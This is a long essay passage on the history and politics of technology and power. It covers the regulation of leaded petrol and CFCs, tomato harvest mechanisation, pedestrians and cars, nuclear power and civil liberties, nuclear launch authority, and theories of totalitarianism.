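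In October 1973 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), won a court order giving the agency 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule that December. Three judges set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court restored it in March 1976. A right to sue lets one lawyer act on behalf of everybody, so it can achieve some of what Olson thought large groups could not do for themselves.

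The carmakers had also changed sides, which helped. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants, so the EPA issued a separate rule that made lead-free petrol available for those cars. Mielke calls it ironic that lead was phased out because it poisoned converters. Bridbord and Hanson give more credit to their own health rule, which aimed to cut lead emissions by 60–65% by 1980 and applied to older cars as well. They aren't neutral, but a converter rule alone would have left lead in the air until the old cars wore out. If Mielke is closer to the truth, the lead companies lost mainly because a bigger industry no longer needed them, and not because they had to answer to the people they had poisoned.

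Between 1976–80 and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98%. But 117 other countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Innospec, a large maker of the additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to buy it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, nearly 99 years after Clark's letter. UNEP credits the bans with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. One of its officials, Rob De Jong, called leaded petrol a mistake from the start, even if people "may not have known it at the time", though that excuse is too generous to Midgley.

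### The tomato harvester

The lead companies had early warning of a danger and played it down. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980), better known for arguing that some technologies require centralised authority, describes a case without such concealment, the mechanisation of California's tomato harvest. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher tomatoes to survive it. The machines cost more than $50,000 each. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

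The machine's price explains much of this. Winner cites savings of $5 to $7 a ton over picking by hand. At $6 a ton, a $50,000 machine pays for itself after about 8,300 tons, so a grower with a few small fields could not justify buying one and then had to compete with growers who could. Nobody seems to have planned this. Winner reports that William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a longer process in which science, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another.

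Growers also had a reason to mechanise that had little to do with the machine, which was the loss of their guest workers. Until the end of 1964, they could hire Mexican workers, called *braceros*, under an agreement between the US and Mexican governments. The US government then ended the programme, against the growers' wishes, to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, measured how much each state had depended on braceros. If farming methods had stayed the same, the loss of almost half a million workers should have raised wages most in the states that had relied on them most. Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on wages or employment. Employers had turned to labour-saving technology and different crops.

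So the growers had lost a political fight before most of them mechanised. The harvester helped them avoid the cost of the new policy, but not defeat it. The study covers American farming in general, and is better at explaining when growers mechanised than which of them survived. A cheaper machine would also have replaced pickers, but it might have left many more than 600 growers in business.

The pickers' losses were large and obvious, so Olson's logic does not explain their defeat. Their weak legal position is a likelier reason. The 1935 federal law protecting trade unions excluded farm workers, and many pickers could not vote. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few large growers, but they lost on appeal in 1989.

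### Cars and the people in front of them

By the end of the 1920s there was roughly one car for every five Americans, and Olson would expect a group as large as drivers to be badly organised. Motor clubs organised them much as his by-product theory describes. People joined for maps, towing and insurance, and the club then represented them at city hall, but nobody had comparable services to sell to pedestrians.

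Peter Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) shows how the clubs and manufacturers used this advantage. An industry association offered newspapers a free service that turned their accident reports into finished articles, many of which blamed the pedestrian. Motor clubs paid for school safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. Campaigners popularised the word "jaywalker", originally an insult for a country bumpkin, and cities made jaywalking an offence.

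These injuries were obvious, unlike lead in the blood, and witnesses could often name the driver. Public outcry led to regulation, but much of it restricted pedestrians. The federal safety law of 1966 mainly improved protection for people inside cars. The European Union has required new models to pass pedestrian impact tests since 2005, and the American road safety agency proposed its own test in 2024.

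Widespread car ownership probably explains much of this. Someone who walks on Monday and drives on Saturday bears some of the danger and gets some of the benefit, and may well vote for the faster road. People who only walk, including children and many of the old and poor, are a minority, and their complaint is partly against the manufacturers and partly against their neighbours. A government can be accountable to its voters and still leave this minority in danger.

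### Chemicals that harmed everyone

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and DuPont made those too. Manufacturers used the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at ground level and more skin cancer.

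By Olson's logic, CFCs should have been one of the worst cases. The harm fell on everyone alive and on people not yet born, and no patient could trace a tumour to a particular spray can. A few chemical companies made most of the product, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. The companies resisted regulation, and after the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, further regulation stalled for several years. The NRDC sued the EPA again in 1984, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

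In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 DuPont refused to stop making them, but later that month it promised to stop. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996, with a few exemptions, and in developing countries in 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

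Having few producers seems to have made CFCs easier to control. Governments had a limited number of factories to watch, and DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the substitutes. A worldwide rule also protected DuPont from rivals who might have kept selling the cheaper CFCs. Ethyl, by contrast, depended heavily on its lead additive and could not expect similar benefits from a rule against lead. The CFC treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries with the cost. When somebody in eastern China resumed making a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected it in air samples, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

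The companies had to give up one harmful product, but they did not become noticeably less powerful. Some of them sold the replacement gases. Several of these gases turned out to warm the climate strongly, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### What brought control

| | Leaded petrol | Tomato harvester | Cars | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered | Plant workers, then nearly every child | Pickers and small growers | Pedestrians | Everyone, including future people |
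| Visible and traceable? | Yes for workers, hardly at all for children | Visible, but partly the work of competition and policy | Yes, immediately | Only through scientific measurement |
| Producers | A few linked companies | Public researchers and, by 1973, about 600 growers | A few large manufacturers and millions of owners | A few chemical companies |
| Time to control | 54 years from the first warning to the 1976 ruling, nearly 99 worldwide | No limit on the machine | Still partial after a century | 13 years to a treaty, 22 to the ban in rich countries |
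| What produced it | Independent science, a new agency, a lawsuit and catalytic converters | Nothing | Safety laws, mostly for people inside cars | Independent science, a treaty, trade rules and substitutes |

The concentration of producers does not predict the delay very well, since lead and CFCs both came from a handful of companies. Visibility does not predict it well either, since governments agreed on a treaty against the invisible harm from CFCs within 13 years but have only partly controlled the obvious danger from cars after a century. With both lead in the 1970s and CFCs in the 1980s, scientists outside the industry had measured the danger, an agency had a duty to act, a small group could sue if it didn't, and at least one powerful company could tolerate the rule. This last condition suggests that victims may have to wait until a powerful company stops needing the product.

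Four cases cannot show which of these conditions caused the two successes. Both involved the same American agency and the same environmental group, and both came when the public was unusually worried about pollution. That worry might have led to the science, the agency and the lawsuits.

### The cases nobody remembers

Historians write about leaded petrol because the harm was enormous and the delay in controlling it was scandalous. They seldom write books about products that regulators stopped after a year, so histories tend to overstate how often producers escape control. Suppose, for illustration, that governments controlled 70 of 100 harmful technologies within five years and 20 after several decades, and never controlled the other 10. If historians wrote about one of the first group, ten of the second and one of the third, producers would escape control for decades in eleven of the twelve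 histories, or 92%, compared with 30% of all the technologies.

The record can also mislead in the other direction, because a harm that nobody detects never becomes a scandal. Mielke notes that before the 1940s scientists could not measure lead in small enough quantities to understand what the additive was doing. The mass spectrometer, developed partly through the atomic bomb project, made this possible. Without it, the lost IQ points might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Famous cases therefore show how producers resist control, but they are a poor guide to how often producers succeed. A fairer test would follow every new industrial chemical that went on sale in a given year, including those that never attracted attention.

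### Late or never

A child born in New York in 1926 was about 50 when the court upheld the lead rule, and any damage lead had done to her brain was permanent. For most of her life she had no way to correct the companies responsible, so their power over her was unaccountable in practice. That power eventually ended, because power lasts only if its holders can protect it against correction, and the lead companies could do so only partly.

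The companies came closest to escaping control at Deepwater, New Jersey, where DuPont made the additive. Rosner and Markowitz recount that the *New York Times* found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning there in about two years. Workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because many of their colleagues had hallucinated insects. DuPont had power over the hospital that treated them, and a local editor said that the company suppressed news about the plant. But that was one town, and a New York reporter could still go there and publish what he found. Nationally, the companies dominated the research on lead until Congress paid for other scientists, but they never controlled the courts or the elections.

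The lead case therefore gives good support to the premise that profits from a harmful product can pay for resistance to control, but much less to the idea that such power keeps growing. Ethyl's influence was largely limited to the additive it was defending, and it shrank once other people could measure the harm. To make their power last, the companies would have needed to keep doing what DuPont did at Deepwater, across a whole country and against people who had begun to look for the evidence, and an additive that made engines run better did not help them do that.

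## Did nuclear technology produce the authoritarian state its critics predicted?

The American environmentalist Denis Hayes, who coordinated the first Earth Day in 1970, wrote in *Rays of Hope* (1977) that building more nuclear reactors must lead society towards authoritarianism. He thought a country might be able to rely on them safely as its main source of energy "only in a totalitarian state".

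Hayes's argument, like the case against leaded petrol, starts from a danger to outsiders. But while Ethyl used its profits to avoid control, here the danger gives the state a reason to control everybody else. Reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or a bomb, and a thief with a few kilograms of it could kill thousands of people who never had a say in nuclear power. Somebody therefore has to guard it, because accounting alone could miss a theft. Ayres (1975) reports in *Policing Plutonium*, a legal article on the same danger, that American rules tolerated an error of 0.5% in a plant's plutonium accounts. A plant that handled ten tonnes a year could lose 50 kilograms within that margin, and Hayes says about 4 kilograms is enough for a bomb. So the authorities would have to watch the workers, and then anyone outside who might bribe a worker or attack a lorry.

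Hayes expected police to infiltrate every dissident organisation and a paramilitary force to guard nuclear fuel at every stage of its journey. He thought the existing guards were inadequate, since a West German member of parliament had toured the world's largest reactor with a two-foot bazooka under his jacket and then presented it to the director. Hayes also thought that a country that went without harsh precautions would eventually suffer a disaster, after which the public would demand even harsher ones.

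The argument gets weaker as it goes on. Fences and armed guards follow fairly directly from the danger. Spying on every dissident follows only if the police have no better way to tell a thief from a protester, and if courts and voters allow it.

### Two kinds of political technology

Langdon Winner quoted Hayes near the start of his 1980 essay on what it could mean for a machine to have politics. Winner distinguishes two possibilities. In the first, someone settles a political issue through the design of a thing. In the 1880s, for example, Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher price, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then unskilled men had replaced the skilled moulders, which destroyed their union. Winner's other example is Robert Moses, who built most of New York's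 parkways. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Moses had some 200 overpasses on Long Island built too low for twelve-foot-high buses, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from the beach the parkways led to.

McCormick and Moses could have chosen other designs. Winner's second category, "inherently political" technologies, offers no such choice, because anyone who adopts the technology also adopts a way of organising people. Winner distinguishes technologies that *require* a particular arrangement of power, because they will not work in practice without it, from those that are only *strongly compatible* with one. Advocates of solar power usually made the weaker claim, that rooftop panels suit a democracy without needing one. He also distinguishes arrangements confined to the people who run the technology from those that extend to the society around them. Friedrich Engels argued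 in 1872 that cotton workers would have to keep the hours set by the steam engine even after a revolution had removed the factory's owners. This requirement applies inside the mill and leaves open how the workers' country should be governed.

Hayes makes the strongest of the four possible claims, that reactors require authority outside the plant. The atom bomb, Winner's clearest case, supports a smaller one. He argues that a weapon so lethal needs a rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable, in democracies and dictatorships alike. Winner adds that democracies must try to stop this way of thinking from spreading to the rest of politics, which implies that they might succeed.

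He was not very hopeful about it. Once a country depends on a dangerous system, he argued, people dismiss objections based on liberty as impractical, and reasons for new controls appear "as spontaneously as flowers in the spring". This would explain how authority could spread without anyone planning it. But his claim is about how people argue, and those who argue for new controls sometimes lose.

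The bridges became the most famous example in the essay, and probably the weakest. In "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges objected that buses and lorries were already banned from the parkways, so the bridges excluded very little that the law did not. Low bridges were normal on such roads, higher ones cost more, and buses could reach the beach by other routes. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper pointed to a bus timetable as evidence that buses did go there. Moses may still have had the intention Caro attributed to him. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that clearance under the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway averaged about 108 inches, compared with 122 and 123 on two similar roads north of the city.

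Joerges's criticism seriously weakens the idea that one can infer an object's politics from its shape. It does not affect the argument about McCormick's machines, which rests on separate evidence, or the argument about the bomb, which depends on what it takes to control one safely. But Joerges also held that things get their political force from the people and rules that authorise their use. That is a reason for caution about reactors, since two countries can run the same reactor under very different laws.

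### What the critics expected

Ayres predicted that employers would investigate workers' politics, finances and sex lives. Kerr-McGee had already used lie detectors at its Oklahoma plutonium plant to question workers about whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had slept with a colleague. Outside the plants, Ayres expected the government to rely on informers and wiretaps. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had called infiltration of suspect groups the most important form of intelligence. Ayres did not expect judges to block the wiretaps, since they had approved all 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and refused only five in 1972.

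He expected worse if plutonium went missing. Plutonium is hard to detect through a wall, so police would have to search whole neighbourhoods, house by house. Soldiers might impose curfews, detain people who obstructed the search and try them in military courts. If the thieves set a deadline of a few hours, brutal interrogations would be inevitable. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, a paper on the same problem, adds that such measures could outlast the emergency by setting legal precedents and shaping officials' habits.

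Ayres's warning depended on whether the United States decided to recycle plutonium. In ordinary American practice, plutonium stayed mixed with used fuel so radioactive that a thief would have needed massive lead containers to carry it. Recycling would separate the plutonium and send it around the country as new fuel. Ayres accepted that the safeguards of the previous twenty years had posed no serious threat to liberty, but he feared a "plutonium economy" and wanted the government to weigh the lost freedoms before starting one.

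The journalist Robert Jungk, who had escaped the Nazis, made no such exception. In *The Nuclear State*, Jungk (1977) denied any fundamental difference between peaceful and military nuclear technology. Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk’s Stand Against Nuclear Energy* summarises his reasons. He argued that surveillance could never end because radioactive waste needs guarding for thousands of years, and that fear of terrorists and of nuclear technology would together lead governments to join all their records on citizens, public and private, into one system. Jungk could soon point to the case of Klaus Traube, a manager in the company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Kalkar. West Germany's secret service had illegally bugged Traube because it suspected him of passing secrets to terrorist sympathisers.

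Even supporters of nuclear power took this danger seriously. The physicist Sir Brian Flowers, who had worked on Britain's bomb and its reactors, led an official inquiry that reached much the same view as Ayres. Flowers (1976), excerpted in *Concerns About the “Plutonium Economy”*, warned that an effective security force would have to infiltrate organisations, monitor members of the public and clear whole areas in an emergency. He worried about what might happen "within the next fifty years". The government replied, in Hansard (1977), that it would plan security into new plants from the start, partly to reduce the need for measures that threatened civil liberties.

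### Fifty years later

The worst American predictions are untested because the United States did not go ahead with the commercial plutonium recycling that Ayres feared. President Carter put it off indefinitely in 1977, mainly to discourage other countries from making bombs. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but fresh uranium was cheaper and the industry did not start again.

France is a much better test. It gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year at La Hague in Normandy, and sends it by lorry to a factory in the far south, which turns it into fuel. In three decades of doing this, France has not imposed martial law or searched whole cities, and its voters have removed several governments. Some of the smaller predictions did come true. After Greenpeace stopped one of the lorries in 2003, the government made information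 about such journeys a defence secret. In 2011 a court fined the state electricity company, EDF, €1.5 million over the hacking of a Greenpeace campaigner's computer. An appeal court cleared the company two years later but upheld the conviction of one of its security staff.

The forecasts about guards and workers were the most accurate. *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* (Diamond, 1981) reports that Britain's atomic constabulary grew from 400 to 600 officers between 1976 and 1979, and that it was the only British police force with automatic weapons and a chief who answered to no elected assembly. Its successor has about 1,500 officers, and since 2023 the law has allowed it to guard non-nuclear sites, a small example of the spillover Winner feared. In 1975 a Virginia utility asked the state legislature for broad powers of arrest and for access to citizens' confidential records. It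 got the power to arrest people on its own property, and a promise of help with inquiries about "local agitators". American reactor workers must now pass criminal-record checks, psychological assessments and drug tests.

Diamond also describes the entrance to an unfinished nuclear plant at Midland, Michigan, where visitors passed armed guards, an X-ray machine, a metal detector and an explosives detector. The plant's owners planned a police force of 100, but they abandoned the reactors in 1984 and converted the plant to burn gas. The entrance checks must have seemed extraordinary in 1981, but most are now familiar to airline passengers, and hijackings did far more than reactors to make them common. Similarly, governments now collect far more information about their citizens than Jungk could have known when he wrote about merged databases, but countries without reactors do so too.

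The policing of protest was often harsh. *Politics of the “Nuclear State”*, an article in the American anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*, reports 5,000 police at the West German site of Grohnde alone, and says that opponents of nuclear power risked a ban from public employment. That ban dated from 1972, however, and mainly targeted communists. In July 1977 a French police grenade killed a young physics teacher at a demonstration against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville.

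But protesters also won, sometimes in court and sometimes at the polls. Local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, in 1975, and it was never built. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up Zwentendorf, a reactor that was already complete. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed their last plants within three years. West Germany finished the reactor at Kalkar but never switched it on. Germany closed its last working reactors in 2023, although Hayes had written that after a certain level of investment "the abandonment of a technology becomes unthinkable".

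Protesters failed to stop the reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, which ran for 35 years. But in 1985 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the authorities had gone too far in banning a march against the plant. Much of the country's law on freedom of assembly rests on that ruling.

If reactors pushed countries towards authoritarian rule, one would expect to see it in their political histories.

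| | Government when power reactors started | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| United States, France, Japan | Elected | Elected |
| Spain | Franco's dictatorship | Elected since 1977 |
| South Korea | Park Chung-hee's dictatorship | Elected since 1987, with many more reactors |
| Taiwan | One party, under martial law | Elected since the 1990s; closed its last reactor in 2025 |
| Ukraine | Soviet one-party rule | Competitive elections, until Russia's full-scale invasion interrupted them |
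| Russia | Soviet one-party rule | Competitive elections in the 1990s, then authoritarian rule |
| China | One-party rule | One-party rule |

More of these countries moved towards democracy than away from it. Reactors probably had little to do with that either, but a cause as strong as Hayes described should have had a visible effect. Chernobyl may even have helped to weaken an authoritarian state. The Soviet government's silence after the 1986 explosion enraged people in Ukraine and Lithuania, where campaigns against reactors grew into campaigns for independence. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, although he had his own reasons for preferring that explanation.

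Nuclear power never became the world's main source of energy, so Hayes could reply that his claim hasn't been tested. That is partly fair. Reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and the plutonium economy that Flowers feared only partly exists. But nuclear power stayed limited partly because voters, courts and investors could refuse it, and Hayes had expected them to lose that ability.

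The critics also treated some things as fixed that engineers could have changed. Diamond reports that experts in the early 1950s urged companies to build reactors underground, where they would be easier to protect. Nobody was interested, partly because building them there would have implied that existing reactors were unsafe. Others proposed putting reactors and fuel plants together in "nuclear parks" so that plutonium would never have to travel by road. Ayres mentions mixing plutonium with something so radioactive that no thief could handle it. The choice between recycling plutonium and leaving it in the waste made an enormous difference, although Winner wrote that no alternative design would make much difference to an inherently political technology.

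Civil nuclear energy still had a problem of unaccountable power, but it resembled the lead industry's control of research more than a police state. In 1965 the AEC suppressed studies that had found high leukaemia rates in two Utah towns downwind of its bomb tests, after an official warned of "adverse public reaction" and lawsuits. It also withheld for more than seven years an estimate that a serious reactor accident could kill 45,000 people. France committed itself to a huge reactor programme in 1974 without first asking parliament. Britain held a public inquiry into a new plutonium plant at Windscale, but Australian Left Review's *Nuclear politics* notes with disapproval that the judge heard 100 days of evidence and then found for the company. Peter Bradford, an American nuclear regulator, described the treatment of critics at hearings as "repressive tolerance", meaning that they were treated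 with perfect courtesy but would never be allowed to affect anything important.

Accountability requires both that officials give reasons for a decision and that someone can correct it. In the United States, Congress made such a correction in 1974, when it abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed faults in the new agency, but the public learned about them from an official investigation.

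### Who can launch the weapons

Nuclear weapons fit Winner's description much better. Atomic secrecy began during the Second World War, as Harold Relyea explains in the same law journal as Diamond. The secrecy was so tight that Vice-President Harry Truman learned what the bomb project was for only when he became president. A president can now order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or any general. Officers check that the order comes from the president, but their procedures do not require them to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

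Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear weapons to guardians, the wise rulers of Plato's *Republic*. People can delegate a decision and still control it if they understand it well enough to take it back. Dahl thought the public no longer understood these decisions well enough. He also didn't think expertise justified the arrangement, because a physicist can say how many people a missile would kill but knows no more than anyone else about whether the deaths would be worth it. His remedies included panels of randomly chosen citizens who would have time to study such questions.

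Elaine Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) argues, more radically, that nuclear weapons are incompatible with government by consent. To fight a conventional war, a leader needs a legislature to declare it and many soldiers to carry it out, each of whom can refuse. Scarry thinks the American Constitution was designed to spread the power to make war in this way. Nuclear weapons remove the need for soldiers' consent, because a few people can do the work of an army. Scarry quotes Richard Nixon's remark that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Mumford had made much the same argument about automation.

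Democracy elsewhere in the system partly makes up for this. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund more weapons. In the 1950s and early 1960s, public alarm about fallout helped bring about a ban on atmospheric tests. These are real controls over how many weapons exist and what governments do with them in peacetime. But they give no control over the half-hour in which a president might use them, and after a large nuclear war there might be no election at which to punish him.

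They also do nothing for foreigners, who make up nearly all the likely victims. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, whose people had no vote in American elections. In 2014 the islands' government brought cases at the International Court of Justice to make the nuclear powers negotiate disarmament. Most of those powers did not accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islanders filed them. The islanders' position looks like domination on Pettit's account.

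However, Scarry's word "monarchy" describes a legal choice more than a property of the bomb. Winner may be right that the weapon requires a disciplined chain of command, but the chain does not need a single person at the top. American launch crews work in pairs so that no officer can fire a missile alone. In the Soviet Union, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff had their own command briefcases, as did the leader. Defenders of sole authority usually argue that a president might have only minutes to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroyed them. Submarines can hide and wait, so a country that relied on them could give several people time to consult. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to require a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons, but Congress has never passed it.

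It is harder to say whether the bomb changed the rest of government. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that presidents' sole control of the bomb led them to expect secrecy and obedience in other matters too. The political scientist Samy Cohen wrote of a "nuclear monarchy" in France in 1986. But American presidents had gained much power from the Depression and two world wars before anyone built a bomb, and the Cold War would have increased it further even without one. Even on Wills's account, the result is a president who has too much power but whom newspapers can criticize freely, which is far from totalitarian rule.

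### Expensive weapons and cheap ones

George Orwell had offered a different explanation in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima. In "You and the Atom Bomb" he argued that a weapon's political effect depends on how hard it is to make. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour central power because only a rich state can build them, while rifles and hand grenades give ordinary people a chance. The atom bomb was the most expensive weapon yet, so he expected two or three enormous states to divide the world, each too strong to be conquered or to be overthrown by its own subjects. He called the stand-off between them a "cold war".

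Rifles and tanks both kill bystanders, yet they have different political effects. Cost would explain that difference, while harm to outsiders would not. Cost also explains other cases: the tomato harvester's price drove out small growers, and Hayes himself thought that the huge sums invested in reactors would give their managers too much power.

Orwell was right that few states would own the bomb. Only nine have it after eighty years, though its high price has not kept out North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries. He was less right about life inside those states, since Britain, France, India and the United States have kept competitive elections. An expensive weapon can therefore concentrate power in a few countries without making each of them a despotism. Cheap weapons do not guarantee freedom either. In Somalia in the 1990s, rifles were everywhere, and villagers answered to whichever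 warlord had the most men.

Orwell and Ayres disagree most sharply about the effects of a cheap bomb. Orwell thought a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism or put an end to the centralised police state. Ayres's thieves have something close to that bomb, because the plutonium industry has done the expensive part, and he expected the police state to grow in response. Ayres seems more convincing here. A government may not be able to stop everyone who owns a cheap bomb, but it can promise to try, and frightened people will probably give it powers they would otherwise refuse.

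If so, cost and harm concentrate power in different ways. An expensive weapon gives power to whoever can afford it, even if nobody is afraid, while a cheap and terrible one gives power to whoever offers protection. Nuclear history is good evidence about expensive weapons but little evidence about cheap ones, because governments have mostly kept plutonium scarce. In one of the largest known seizures of smuggled plutonium, at Munich airport in 1994, German police found about 360 grams, less than a tenth of what Hayes thought a bomb would need. Undercover agents had posed as buyers, and the German parliament spent years investigating whether the country's intelligence service had arranged the smuggling.

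## What is totalitarianism, and how far did it depend on technology?

Denis Hayes and Robert Jungk feared that nuclear reactors would lead to a totalitarian state. The word "totalitarian" was already half a century old, and was first used to complain about local elections in Italy.

In May 1923 Giovanni Amendola, a liberal politician, described how the Fascists were taking over local councils. The rules set aside some seats for the runner-up, so the Fascists ran two lists of candidates and took both the majority's and the minority's seats. Amendola called this a *sistema totalitario*, a system for winning everything. Fascists beat him severely in July 1925, and he died the following April.

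Mussolini had meanwhile adopted the insult. In June 1925 he praised his movement's "fierce totalitarian will", and that autumn he announced that everything belonged within the state and nothing outside it. The philosopher Giovanni Gentile helped him develop this into a doctrine for an Italian encyclopaedia in 1932. In practice Mussolini controlled much less. The Catholic Church kept its own organisations, and Italy kept its king, who dismissed Mussolini in 1943. The first regime to call itself totalitarian was therefore one of the weaker examples. During the 1930s writers increasingly applied the word to both Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, and their pact in August 1939 made the comparison seem natural.

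### Arendt's theory

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian rule was a new form of government, not just a very harsh tyranny. A tyrant uses terror until his opponents give up, but in Germany and the Soviet Union terror grew after the opposition had collapsed, and the police arrested people who had done nothing and planned nothing.

Arendt explained this by ideology, which she understood as the belief that one law drives all of history (a struggle between races for the Nazis, between classes for the Bolsheviks). Followers of an ideology deduce everything else from that law, whatever experience may suggest. If they believe a class is already doomed, they see killing its members as only speeding history up, whether or not any of them is guilty of anything.

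She also thought such a regime needed people who could not rely on one another. She distinguished isolation, in which people cannot act together politically but keep their work and private lives, from loneliness, in which they have lost their place among other people. Ordinary tyrants isolate their subjects, while totalitarian movements recruit lonely people and then create more of them, because when the police arrest a man, his friends may denounce him to save themselves.

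In Arendt's account, a totalitarian movement must keep changing. If it settled down, people could learn its rules and officials could feel safe in their jobs, so its leaders keep naming new enemies and setting up offices that duplicate the old ones. This makes her definition strict enough to exclude Mussolini's Italy for most of its existence, and she thought the Soviet Union stopped being fully totalitarian after Stalin died in 1953.

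Arendt's book says little about technology and far more about antisemitism, imperialism and the masses of people whom war and unemployment had uprooted. But she describes a filing system that the tsar's secret police had reportedly invented. Each suspect had a large card with his name in a circle at the centre, surrounded by coloured circles for his friends and acquaintances. Arendt remarked that only the size of the card limited the method, and that in theory one gigantic sheet could show how everybody in the country was connected. She thought such a chart technically difficult but not impossible, and called it the dream of the totalitarian police, who on her account wanted it long before anyone could make it.

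### Friedrich and Brzezinski's six traits

Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, two Harvard political scientists, gave technology much more weight. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), they defined totalitarian rule by six traits that occur together and held that modern technology "conditioned" four of them.

| Trait | Link to modern technology |
|---|---|
| An official ideology covering all of life | None |
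| A single mass party, usually led by one man | None |
| Terror by a secret police | Better means of supervising people and controlling their movements |
| A near-monopoly of mass communication | Press, radio and film |
| A near-monopoly of weapons | Arms that no private citizen can match |
| Central direction of the economy | Devices for reporting, cataloguing and calculating |

Their argument about weapons resembles Orwell's. An American farmer with a gun could once have stood up to soldiers, but ordinary people don't own bombers. They concluded that no earlier despot could have built a totalitarian state, even if he had wanted to.

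Technology does not necessarily produce a totalitarian state. Friedrich and Brzezinski pointed out that every modern state has a near-monopoly of weapons, and that Britain under its post-war Labour government had central direction of the economy. Britain also had radio and film. Democracies therefore share some of the traits on their list that depend on technology. The ideology and the party, which most clearly separate Stalin's Russia from Attlee's Britain, do not depend on technology.

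### The historians' objections

Many historians came to think that the concept hid more than it explained. Michael Geyer, who studies Germany, and Sheila Fitzpatrick, who studies the Soviet Union, edited the best-known statement of this view, *Beyond Totalitarianism* (2009). They had specialists on the two countries write most of the chapters in pairs, to find out how alike the regimes were.

The Nazi and Soviet regimes were very different in some respects. Hitler disliked paperwork, his cabinet never met after February 1938, and officials in rival offices competed to guess what he wanted. Stalin read files late into the night and worked through a party organization that lasted nearly forty years after his death. The Nazis left most factories with their owners, whereas the Soviet state took over nearly all factories. Germans who were not Jewish, political opponents or members of another persecuted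 group could often live without much fear of the police. In the Soviet Union, the police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them loyal communists.

The concept also makes rulers look more effective than they were. In their chapter on everyday life, Fitzpatrick and Alf Lüdtke dispute that these regimes isolated people from one another. Families and friendships survived, and new ties formed at work and in the army. Soviet citizens needed friends even to get decent shoes, because the shops were often empty.

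Politicians also used the word. When President Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey in 1947, he spoke of "totalitarian regimes", which linked the Soviet Union, a recent ally, with Hitler. In 1979 Jeane Kirkpatrick, later President Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that right-wing autocracies sometimes became democracies while communist states did not. This gave the United States a reason to support friendly dictators. Ten years later, communist governments fell across eastern Europe.

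Defenders of the term reply that it can be useful to politicians and still be accurate. Amendola was using it more than twenty years before the Cold War, and some of its keenest later users lived under communism. The Czech dissident Václav Havel called the Czechoslovakia of the 1970s "post-totalitarian", because habit and small daily pretences had largely replaced mass terror there. Two regimes can both be totalitarian and still differ, just as Britain and the United States are both democracies with different constitutions.

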